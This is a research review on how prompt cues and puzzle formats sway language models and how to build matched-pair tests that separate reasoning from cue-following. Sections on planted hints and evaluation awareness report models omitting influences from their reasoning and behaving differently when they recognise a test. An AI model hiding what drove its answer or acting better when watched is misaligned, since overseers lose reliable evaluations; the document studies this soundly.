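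In an invented example, someone puts three tomatoes on a plate, turns the plate upside down and carries it into the next room. The model is asked how many tomatoes are on the plate. It might simply count them, but the phrase "most realistic" could prompt it to consider what would happen to them. The phrase is a milder cue than "this is a trick question" because it does not favour surprising answers. If the plate stays upright, the most realistic answer is three. A model that follows the instruction sensibly will get both versions right, but one that treats the phrase as a sign that the count is always wrong will also answer zero for the upright plate. SimpleBench reports no scores on matched controls, so its results cannot show which way models interpret the phrase.

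The leaderboard scores also can't show how much the phrase raises scores, since every model on the leaderboard gets it. SimpleBench also tested some models with a prompt engineered for the benchmark. It describes the gains as "slight improvements" and suggests that fundamental limitations remain. If so, they were limitations of the models available at the time. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, and Claude Fable later scored 81.9%.

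A general warning could not add much on this test. Random guessing among the six options scores 16.7%, while ruling out the obvious option and guessing among the other five scores 20%, assuming the obvious option is always wrong. Ruling it out helps more if a model usually picks it, as GPT-4o mini may have done, since it scored only 10.7%. On a two-option question, such as whether to walk or drive, ruling out the obvious answer leaves only the right one.

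### Prompts for the car wash question

Jo became interested in the car wash question after InterviewMate, an application that coaches people during job interviews, recommended driving when other chatbots recommended walking. To find out which part of InterviewMate's instructions was responsible, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Times the model chose driving |
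|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with more background | 20 of 20 |

STAR is a method for answering interview questions in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo thinks it worked because the model had to write down its task before recommending anything. The responses support this. With only the adviser role and STAR, the task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and about getting the person there in the three failures.

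According to the facts about the user, the car was parked in the driveway and its owner was at home, so the car could not already be at the car wash. The model still recommended walking 14 times out of 20. Uncertainty about where the car was therefore does not explain most of the failures, at least for this model.

Jo also reports that models recovered less often from a wrong answer if they had used STAR, because they had already built an argument for walking. This is plausible, but models gave only four wrong answers with STAR and recovered from two of them.

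The second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. With the short STAR prompt, the model scored 100 out of 100. Jo then put the same method inside InterviewMate's full prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model chose driving 0 out of 20 times with one user profile and 6 out of 20 times with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion before reasoning. In a separate trial, the response began with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The main trials support this explanation less. If the model had only answered too early, its later reasoning should usually have mentioned that the car had to be there, but none of the 20 responses with the first profile did, and only seven with the second did.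 The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, and either instruction could have led it to leave out the reasoning.

The perfect score with the short prompt is also hard to interpret, because the study did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions. The newer model might have done better than Sonnet 4.5 even without the prompt.

Neither study can separate insight from bias, because both use a single question whose right answer is "drive". The task statements make insight the more likely explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but a model might write "get the car to the car wash" even if the user only wanted to buy a gift card there. Asking the gift card version with the same six sets of instructions would have shown whether STAR made the model check what the errand required.

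### Instructions tested on matched pairs

Li and colleagues did test instructions with controls. They added each of three instructions to both versions of their 100 matched scenarios and gave these to four models, seven times each. One asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal, and the third to break the goal down into steps or resources. They planned these 12 comparisons in advance.

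They also tried a fourth instruction, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing. They analysed it separately because it hints at the difference between the two versions. The table shows how many points each instruction added to selectivity.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine something missing |
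|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −1.9 | −5.6 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −4.4 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +1.0 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +4.1 | −31.1 |

Of the 12 planned comparisons, only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six of the estimates were negative.

With the instruction to list conditions, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the trick questions rose by only 0.4 points, but its rate of over-activation on the controls rose by 4.9 points. Without the controls, the instruction would have looked harmless.

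DeepSeek R1 reacted far more strongly to the fourth instruction. Its over-activation rose by 31 points, while its accuracy on the trick questions hardly changed. It apparently treated an imagined omission as real when answering. The other three models did not react this way, so the same wording can make one model treat ordinary questions as tricks while barely affecting another.

Asking for care may still be useful despite these results. Three of the four models already answered more than 90% of the trick questions correctly, so they had little room to improve on those. The more common error was over-activation, and none of the instructions warned against it. An instruction to check whether a suspected condition applies might have worked better. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording of each instruction.

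Listing conditions had seemed to help much more on the earlier set of 500 prompts. GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of them correctly all ten times, up from 65.8%, and Llama 4 Scout answered 57.8%, up from 51.2%. But Llama improved only on the rewrites without a hidden condition, from 28.4% to 58.2%. On the trick questions, it fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the instruction made Llama worse at noticing hidden conditions. But the average of the two shares rose from about 48% to 58%, so the model may simply have become less suspicious, answering fewer trick questions correctly but more of the others. The rewrites are not close enough to the originals to show which explanation is right. Either way, the instruction seems to have pushed Llama towards plain answers, the opposite of its effect on GPT-5.4 in the matched pairs.

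Information about a trick can also mislead a model that marks answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 responses whose correctness a program had already determined. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, its marks matched the program's every time. When it was also given notes written for the trick version, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it marked 95 of the 96 correct responses to controls as wrong. The notes were false for the controls, so GPT-5.4 was partly following instructions, but it did not check the notes against the question.

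### An instruction that matched the answer key

An instruction can also seem to help because it favours the answer that is correct for most of the test questions. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events. One finding was that parents picked their children up late more often after daycare centres introduced fines for lateness. The study classed 21 of the findings as counterintuitive.

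The questions were either yes-or-no or about whether something increased, decreased or did not change significantly. The models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, one of which mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect.

This prompt lowered overall accuracy from 80.8% to 57.1%. The statistical analysis suggested that it had a relative benefit on the counterintuitive cases, but this was because 13 of those 21 cases were yes-or-no questions with the answer "no", which the false consensus also implied, and not because the prompt helped models resist their first impressions. On the other eight, where the right answer was an increase or a decrease, accuracy fell from 70% with a plain question to 41.6% with this prompt.

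The same imbalance makes another of the study's results less impressive. Across all prompts, the models answered 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which the paper attributes to the simpler format. But at least 13 of the 14 yes-or-no questions had the answer "no", so a model that always said no would have scored at least 93% without using any knowledge of policy.

Telling the models to act as experienced econometricians also had an unintended effect. On the questions with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 72% to 53.3%, and in 65% of the errors the models answered "no significant change". The role may have made the models cautious and so more likely to choose this answer, the most cautious of the three.

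Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, raised accuracy on the three-answer questions to 93.1%. This is better evidence of improved judgement than a gain on the yes-or-no questions would be, because consistently favouring one answer is unlikely to produce such a gain. The result also differs from Li and colleagues', perhaps because the models had more room to improve.

Yanjie He stresses that reasoning helped less on the counterintuitive cases (13.8 points) than on the obvious ones (26.7 points). This difference is less certain than the overall gain because it depends on eight counterintuitive cases and because three people who checked the classification agreed only moderately.

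### Labels such as "brainteaser"

The simplest way to test a warning is to add a label to the question and change nothing else. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the car wash question reported that GPT-5.2, with thinking on, answered "walk" to the plain question and "drive" when the same question began with "Try this brainteaser".

This anecdote covers only two responses, and models often change their answers between runs. Even if the effect is real, the label may only have made the model reject the obvious answer. To find out, an experimenter would have to add the label to the gift card question too, and repeat both questions many times across many scenarios. No published study appears to have done this with text questions.

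The closest controlled test is *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), which uses 300 new images based on 25 well-known illusions. Some images contained the illusion, some reversed it so that it favoured the other answer, and the rest were controls without the features that cause it. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking on and off, on every image with eight wordings of the question.

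When the models were asked how the picture looked, warning them not to be fooled by appearances reduced illusion answers, especially with thinking on. Telling them that the picture was an illusion or naming the illusion did not reduce these answers. Even when the prompt stated the truth, for example that two lines were the same length, the models gave the illusion answer 71% to 89% of the time.

This experiment measured something different from Ullman's, in which the words "In the following visual illusion" made leading models report illusions in ordinary pictures, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Two equal lines in an illusion look unequal to people, so someone asked how they look can correctly say "unequal". Ullman's models were wrong to report illusions because nothing in their pictures was deceptive.

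The models may have given fewer illusion answers after the warning because they became readier to answer "same", not because they looked more carefully. They would then also make more mistakes about lines that really differ, but Watanabe reports accuracy on images with a real difference of 10% only for the neutral question. Recognition of the famous figures also affected the models' answers. For four of the 25 illusions, both models gave the illusion answer to at least 90% of the control images, with thinking on or off.

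Asking a different question had a much larger effect than any label. When the models were asked which line was actually longer, or for the equivalent physical fact, the rate of illusion answers fell to between 0.4% and 13%. They also usually detected real differences, with accuracy ranging from 77% for Haiku without thinking to almost 100% for the others. The prompt only had to make clear whether the question was about the lines themselves or how they look, without identifying the picture as a trick.

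## What models' written reasoning and internal states reveal

When a model gets an altered riddle wrong, its reasoning trace or internal activity might show whether it followed the format or remembered the original, which the answer alone doesn't show. Models sometimes write that they are using a cue. When Balepur and colleagues tested models without showing them the questions, for example, one model chose a number because it was the "messiest". But those models had little other information to use, and a model that sees the whole question may not mention a cue it uses.

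### Planting a cue and looking for it in the trace

Researchers measure how often models leave an influence out of their written reasoning by adding a known influence to the prompt. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models MMLU questions first without a cue and then with one, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggested. Another model then judged whether the response described the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the sentence about the professor.

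One question is which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The right answer is Mississippian, but the professor prefers Hohokam. A response passes if the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. It fails if the model simply asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds.

DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the changed answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. Other cues produced lower rates:

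| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marks the right option in solved examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| An answer inserted into the model's own earlier turn | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

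These rates may be slightly too low. Models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, while the cues typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. So in some of the cases where a model changed its answer without mentioning the cue, the cue probably had no influence.

Later studies found that models acknowledge hints at widely varying rates. A team at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds on 12 open reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Their rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The measured rate also depends on how researchers classify the responses. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276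 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Models mention hints much more often in their traces than in their final answers. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary and omits most of the reasoning. Either way, researchers learn less about models whose developers don't release the full trace.

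### Asking models to report hints

If models don't mention cues unprompted, a tester could instruct them to. Mehta (2026) tried this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* with 11 models and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for a Qwen model. This rate is not comparable with Chua and Evans's rates, because it includes trials in which the hint did not affect the answer and there was no influence to describe.

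Mehta then told models to check each question for hints and to state any they noticed. They appeared to do so in every trial of the main experiment. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hints, models appeared to report a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%).

The true rate of false reports could be much lower. Mehta counted a response as a report if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "hint", "notice" and "observe", and nobody checked the classifications by hand. A model that correctly wrote "I don't notice any hints" would therefore have counted as reporting one.

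The instruction also seems to have made the hints more effective. In a separate comparison, models chose the hinted wrong answer 29.5% of the time without the instruction and 53.2% with it, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. These figures don't depend on the word list, though the questions may have differed between the two conditions.

Asking models afterwards whether they noticed a hint is no more reliable. In trials with an ordinary prompt, models said they had noticed a hint in 99.4% of replies to a follow-up question, and Mehta concludes that they deliberately avoid mentioning hints. But the question suggested that there might be hints, and models may have said yes for that reason. The published figures also conflict, because they include 317 trials in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it and then denied seeing it, while the reported confirmation rates allow only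 about 33 denials.

### When a cue takes hold

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a cue can still show where the cue enters the reasoning. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added to medical questions either an invented clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. All three models they tested followed the bare assertion more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time with the assertion and 21% with the invented claim.

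They then took 40 traces, 20 for each cue, in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence and attached the part before the cut to the same question without the cue. The model finished the reasoning 30 times from each cut. Since the question no longer contained the cue, any remaining bias towards the wrong answer had to come from the partial trace.

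With invented evidence, half of the completions gave the wrong answer once the model had the first 35% of the trace, compared with the first 72% for the bare assertion (medians across traces). The evidence seems to have shaped the reasoning from early on, while the assertion mostly affected the conclusion.

The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one small model and from questions on which the cue had a clear effect. Linzmayer and Elhadad also did not compare these traces with traces written without a cue. Models may normally settle on an answer late, in which case the 72% would be little evidence of an effect specific to the assertion.

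The same method could test when a familiar puzzle format starts to mislead a model. On the imitation paradoxes, models typically began by comparing the question to a famous problem, which suggests that the format influences them early.

### Planted hints and puzzle format

These rates probably do not apply to trick questions. A planted hint is a separate piece of text that points to one answer. Researchers can remove it without changing the question, and a model can describe it in a few words. Puzzle format, by contrast, is spread over the whole text, and the implication that an answer is surprising may not come from any particular word. Neither cue necessarily points to a specific answer.

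The best evidence on this problem comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and information about the user's preferences. The explicit version summarized those preferences, while the implicit version provided raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer them. When an answer followed the preference, a second model checked the reasoning trace for a stated decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

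All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated this decision more often with the explicit cues. This is probably not because they missed the implicit cues, since each of the 11 models that took a separate test identified the intended preference from them more than 80% of the time. The explicit and implicit cues also differed in wording and format, so directness may not explain the whole gap.

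Puzzle format is even less explicit than a browser history, so models may mention it even less often. But explicitness isn't the only factor, because models almost never described the influence of "Are you sure?", which is an obvious cue. If a model solves a riddle without mentioning the format, that is therefore weak evidence that the format played no part.

### Recognising a test

Models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test, mentioning a diffuse cue that no one planted. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and study it mainly because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual. It also matters for trick questions, because a model that recognises it is being tested has more reason to expect a catch.

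Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted models' reasons for suspecting a test into four categories, which Needham and colleagues had proposed in 2025:

- task formatting, such as multiple-choice options or stiff, formal wording
- synthetic inputs, such as obviously invented names or websites
- memory of a known benchmark
- reasoning about why someone would ask the question

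Researchers asked six small models whether various prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, two categories of reason accounted for over 90% of the reasons given. In the largest models, with about 12 to 14 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and memory and reasoning about the asker's purpose made up about 35%.

A model may invent a reason when asked for one, but a second experiment suggests that wording did affect the classifications. Singh and Chaudhary took prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests and had a language model replace test-like phrases with ones more typical of real use. On average, this changed the classification of 48% of the prompts.

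Models also mention tests without being asked about them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read Qwen3.5-27B's traces for signs that Qwen had recognised a test question. The judge found such signs for 43.0% of TruthfulQA prompts, 34.5% of MMLU prompts and 44.5% of prompts from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 7.5% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the high rates to the benchmarks' structured answer formats.

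Such remarks are much rarer on some other tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models took MASK, a test of honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The models and the judge were also different, so the test's format may not explain the whole difference.

Of the four categories, the closest to puzzle format is task formatting, which mostly concerns the layout and style of exams. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily answer differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, apparently with only modest effects on its behaviour. A model can also notice that a question may be a trick and still get it wrong. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a chatbot calls the car wash question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommends walking.

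### Swapping internal states

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, so some researchers look inside the model instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If two ways of asking a question produce different activations, researchers can swap the activations between them and see whether the answer changes.

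In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the activations that two prompts produced in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. One prompt told the model to reason step by step and pick out the correct options, and the other to pick out the wrong ones. Both lead to the same answer if the model reasons consistently. The activations for the two prompts were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate in the late ones.

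The swap works as follows:

1. Add a new token with no meaning of its own to the end of both prompts, at the same position.
2. Run the model on the "wrong options" prompt and save the new token's activations in the middle layers (11 to 20 in Qwen).
3. Run the model on the "correct options" prompt, but overwrite the new token's activations in those layers with the saved ones.
4. Let the model write its answer as usual, and compare it with the answer it gives without the swap.
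5. Repeat the procedure in the other direction.

The text of each prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the swapped activations. The swaps changed some answers, but not reliably. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the swap.

Swapping the activations raised accuracy in both directions, which is odd. If the activations simply carried the better or worse of two strategies, a swap should help one prompt and hurt the other. The scoring may partly explain this. Gao and colleagues used two wordings of each prompt and counted a question as correct only if both led to the right answer, so accuracy would also rise if the swap made the answers to the two wordings agree more often.

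Separate activations don't prove that the model reasons in two different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how an internal feature can distinguish reasoning from other text just by responding to certain words. The two prompts here differ in such words, "correct" and "wrong". As a check, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros or random numbers, which disrupted the responses far more than the swap did. This shows that the content of the activations matters, but doesn't show which part.

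*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) demonstrates a stricter check. The experiments test whether a model draws on its internal record of a planted cue, a sentence that attributes a wrong answer to an expert, when it later explains its choice. In the most promising case, changing the activations along a direction that represented the cue clearly affected the explanation. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and calculated a new direction in the same way, the new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent evidence was therefore unrelated to the cue's identity. The more usual comparison, with a random direction of similar shape, would not have revealed this.

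Activations have also been a poor guide to whether a model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning the test in its trace. When the system prompt described this habit as the model's own, the model added the sign to 99.9% of its TruthfulQA responses. The rate fell to 0.5% when the system prompt also included a statement that this was not an evaluation. A rational solver should become less suspicious after reading such a statement, but the model may just have taken it as an instruction about the sign.

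They then used three methods to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. The methods' best median AUCs across four sets of prompts were 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers had developed the methods on the original Qwen model, and training may have changed how the copy represents tests. Even so, this was a fairly easy case. The copy relied on conspicuous cues, and the researchers could check their predictions against the sign, which an ordinary model doesn't produce when it recognises a riddle's format.

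## How to build a test that a cue cannot pass

A model's written reasoning and activations do not reliably show whether it used a cue, so a tester has to rely mainly on the model's answers. The test therefore needs questions that a model following the cue would answer differently from one that reasons.

Three hypothetical solvers take a test with 50 trick questions and 50 matched controls. The first reasons correctly about every question, the second always gives the surprising answer, and the third always gives the plain one.

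| Solver | Accuracy on trick questions | Accuracy on controls | Overall accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 points |
| Always surprising | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always plain | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 points |

Accuracy on the trick questions cannot distinguish the first two solvers. Overall accuracy can, but it depends on the mix of questions. The second solver gets every trick question right and every control wrong, so its overall accuracy equals the share of trick questions in the test. With 80 trick questions and 20 controls, it would score 80% and the third solver 20%. Selectivity, the rate of trick answers to trick questions minus the rate for controls, is zero for the second and third solvers whatever the mix.

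### The origin of paired tests

Researchers used paired sentences long before anyone tested chatbots on riddles. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from the early 2010s, pairs "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" with the same sentence ending in "small". Changing that word changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for repairing existing tests. Experts edit a test question slightly, usually changing the right answer but leaving any accidental cues in place. The edited versions form a contrast set. In one dataset, models judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" in a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other makes it false.

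They did this for ten datasets and measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. On the photograph task, a leading model of the time scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited questions, but was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. On film reviews the figures were 93.8%, 84.2% and 77.8%. Consistency is harder to achieve on larger sets. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get 81% of pairs completely right but only 73% of triples.

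Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, applied the same strict scoring to the Winograd twins, which testers had usually marked separately. A model earned a point only if it got both twins right, so the score from guessing fell from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. These figures imply that it never got both twins wrong, so each of its mistakes came from giving both sentences the same answer, as a model would if it ignored the changed word.

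Li and colleagues later added a requirement that people confirm the reversal for every pair, and a score that separates missed tricks from over-activation.

### Name the cues and write the pairs

A test-builder should start by listing the habits that could let a model answer correctly without reasoning. For riddles, one habit is to look for wordplay whenever the text ends with "How is this possible?" For everyday advice, one might be to recommend the less convenient option. The list determines which features the controls must keep.

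Here is an invented trick question: "I'm busy today, and my brother is walking past the photo shop. I need to get my passport photo taken. Should I go myself or send him?" The person asking has to go because the photo must show them, although sending the brother seems like the obvious answer. Changing "taken" to "printed" creates a control question where sending him is the right answer. The brother's route, the two options and the length stay the same, so a solver that always recommends the less convenient option will get the control wrong.

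Li and colleagues limited each edit to a single fact and required the two versions of a question to have at least 80% character similarity. Some trick questions have no such control version. In one candidate question, the tempting option was to release software without testing it, and no edit could make people prefer that. Dropping these questions limits the test to tricks that a small edit can remove.

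An edit can also change how hard a question is. In one of Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the control, they have three umbrellas and it is raining, so two facts have changed. In another control, the question is which is largest, "A tiny triangle, a medium circle, or a large rectangle?", and the wording almost reveals the answer.

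To check whether their edits had made the questions harder, Gardner and colleagues answered samples from four of their datasets themselves, with nobody answering examples they had edited. Their accuracy barely changed on film reviews (94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after), but on one reading test it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. The model's score on that test fell by 15.1 points, so harder or less clear questions may explain a good part of the drop.

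Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because doing so tailors the test to that model's weaknesses. Li and colleagues used Claude to draft their scenarios but finalized each batch of pairs before testing any model on it.

### Have people confirm that the answer reverses

Each rater should see only one version of a pair and be free to answer "both", "neither" or "it depends". For the passport question, some raters might answer "it depends" to the "printed" version, because the brother would need a copy of the photo. Changing the word to "collected" would solve this, but people rarely talk about getting a photo collected. Clear controls can sound less natural, so test builders should have raters score each version for naturalness and publish the difference.

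Skipping this step can make a good solver look worse. Suppose five of the 50 controls also allow the trick answer, but the answer key accepts only the plain one. A solver that reasons well but gives the trick answer on those five will appear to over-activate 10% of the time, and its selectivity will fall from 100 points to 90.

Raters rejected many of Li and colleagues' 141 candidate questions. In the end, 100 made the final test, 24 were excluded for recorded reasons, and 17 failed the last round. One excluded question assumed that a jewellery shop can't replace a watch battery, though many can. If the same share survived, a builder who wants 50 pairs would need to draft about 70. Having five people rate each version would take 700 ratings, before any rewrites. Writing the edits is quicker, and usually took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes each.

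Some test builders have people check only a sample. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), the English grammar test BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 patterns, and its makers had people judge five pairs per pattern. The majority agreed with the answer key on 96.4% of the sampled pairs. Sampling is reasonable when a template generates the pairs, since they share a structure. Handwritten trick questions can each have a different flaw, so people should check every pair.

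### Mix the questions and audit the wording

The builder should then shuffle equal numbers of trick questions and controls and give each one to the model in a separate conversation, because showing both versions together would highlight the word that changed. With an even split, recognising the test does not reveal whether a particular question has a trick.

A surface audit of paired questions should check whether style reveals which version contains the trick. If the controls tend to be longer, a solver could use length to decide when to give a surprising answer and pass the paired test without reasoning. The builder can check for such cues by training a simple classifier to separate trick questions from controls using features such as length, number of negations and punctuation. Both versions of a pair should always be in the same set, either training or test.

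### Run a version with the question hidden

When both versions of a pair have the same two options and opposite answers, a solver given only the options should score about 50%. A very different score would mean that the options differ somewhere or that the answer key is wrong.

Hiding only part of the question is more informative. Elazar and colleagues kept just the part of each Winograd sentence that contained the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". This fragment makes little sense on its own, so RoBERTa should have scored about 50%, but it scored 64.9%. On Winogrande, a newer and much larger set of such sentences, it scored 53.1%. Some Winograd sentences therefore give away the answer in the fragment, even though experts wrote them to avoid this.

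A model may do badly on a hidden-question test because it has not learned the test's patterns. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that, before releasing a test, designers train a model on part of it with the essential information hidden, then test the model on the rest. Their tests were about images and videos, so they used a text-only model, which could not see them. They split each test into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until it had answered every question.

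Before training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and 24.2% on those in MMStar. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, so VSI-Bench had far more patterns to learn. CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, and "books" was the correct answer to 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned books.

This method suits large tests. With only 50 pairs, a model would have 40 to learn from in each round, so its failure to find a pattern would be weak evidence that none exists.

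When an audit finds a cue, rewriting the questions is usually better than deleting them. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench to make it harder to answer without the videos. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. They released the result as a separate test because it no longer measured the same mix of skills.

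Other filtering methods have similar problems. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that removing whatever a particular model finds easy can eliminate whole skills from a test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that one such filter tends to keep questions on which people disagree. A targeted filter can at least remove more of the cue while keeping the same number of questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo and colleagues compared their targeted method with this older one on TruthfulQA. Both methods kept 476 pairs, but the classifier separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.603 in the older method's selection and 0.528 in theirs.

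A builder who does have to delete a question should delete its partner too, or the test will no longer be balanced.

### Choose the answer format and instruct the grader

With two fixed options, a program can mark the answers. Keeping the options in the same order for both versions protects against a preference for one position, because a solver that always picks the first option will get only one of each pair right. But the options may suggest the trick answer, and a third option such as "none of the above" would add other cues.

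Free responses avoid these problems but need a grader, and a careless instruction to the grader can ruin the test. In Li and colleagues' marking experiment, GPT-5.4 graded all 480 responses accurately with a neutral rubric. When given notes on the trick version's hidden condition, however, it marked 95 of the 96 correct responses to controls as wrong.

The notes caused no grading mistakes on the 360 responses to questions where the condition applied, so a tester who checked the grader only on trick questions would have found none. Another 24 responses to controls really were wrong, so the true error rate on controls was 20%, but GPT-5.4 marked 99% of the control responses wrong.

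If a grader made this error on the 50 controls in the imaginary test, the solver that reasons would appear to have a selectivity of about 1 point, almost the same as the solver that always gives the surprising answer. Test builders should grade each version by its own answer key, leave out notes about what the pair is meant to test, and check the grader separately on controls.

Even a neutral rubric may be less reliable for free responses, because the responses in this experiment were choices between two labelled options. Fascendini and colleagues compared their grader's judgments with a person's on one-sentence answers to riddles, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but 0.81 to 0.83 on whether the reasoning was literal or inventive. A score based on correctness is therefore somewhat safer than one based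 on the type of reasoning.

### Score by pair

For scoring, the builder sorts the pairs into four groups. Suppose a fourth, more realistic solver takes the test of 50 pairs:

| Result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 30 |
| Only the trick question right | 14 |
| Only the control right | 4 |
| Both versions wrong | 2 |

The model gets 44 of 50 trick questions right (88%) and gives the trick answer to 16 of 50 controls (32%), so its selectivity is 56 points. Selectivity also equals the number of pairs with both answers right minus the number with both wrong, divided by the total number of pairs, because pairs with only one right answer contribute nothing: (30 − 2) / 50 = 56%.

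The strict score counts only pairs in which both answers are right, which gives 60%. It doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so a solver that flips a coin would score about 25% on it but about zero on selectivity. Both measures are stricter than ordinary accuracy, which gives half credit for getting one version right. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of how models detect misogyny in mixed Hindi and English text, notes that two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ substantially on the strict score.

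In practice, selectivity and the strict score may be almost the same. Across Li and colleagues' ten models and 100 scenarios, there was only one case in which a model usually got both versions wrong. The results should still include the two middle groups, because they show whether a solver tends to over-activate or to miss tricks.

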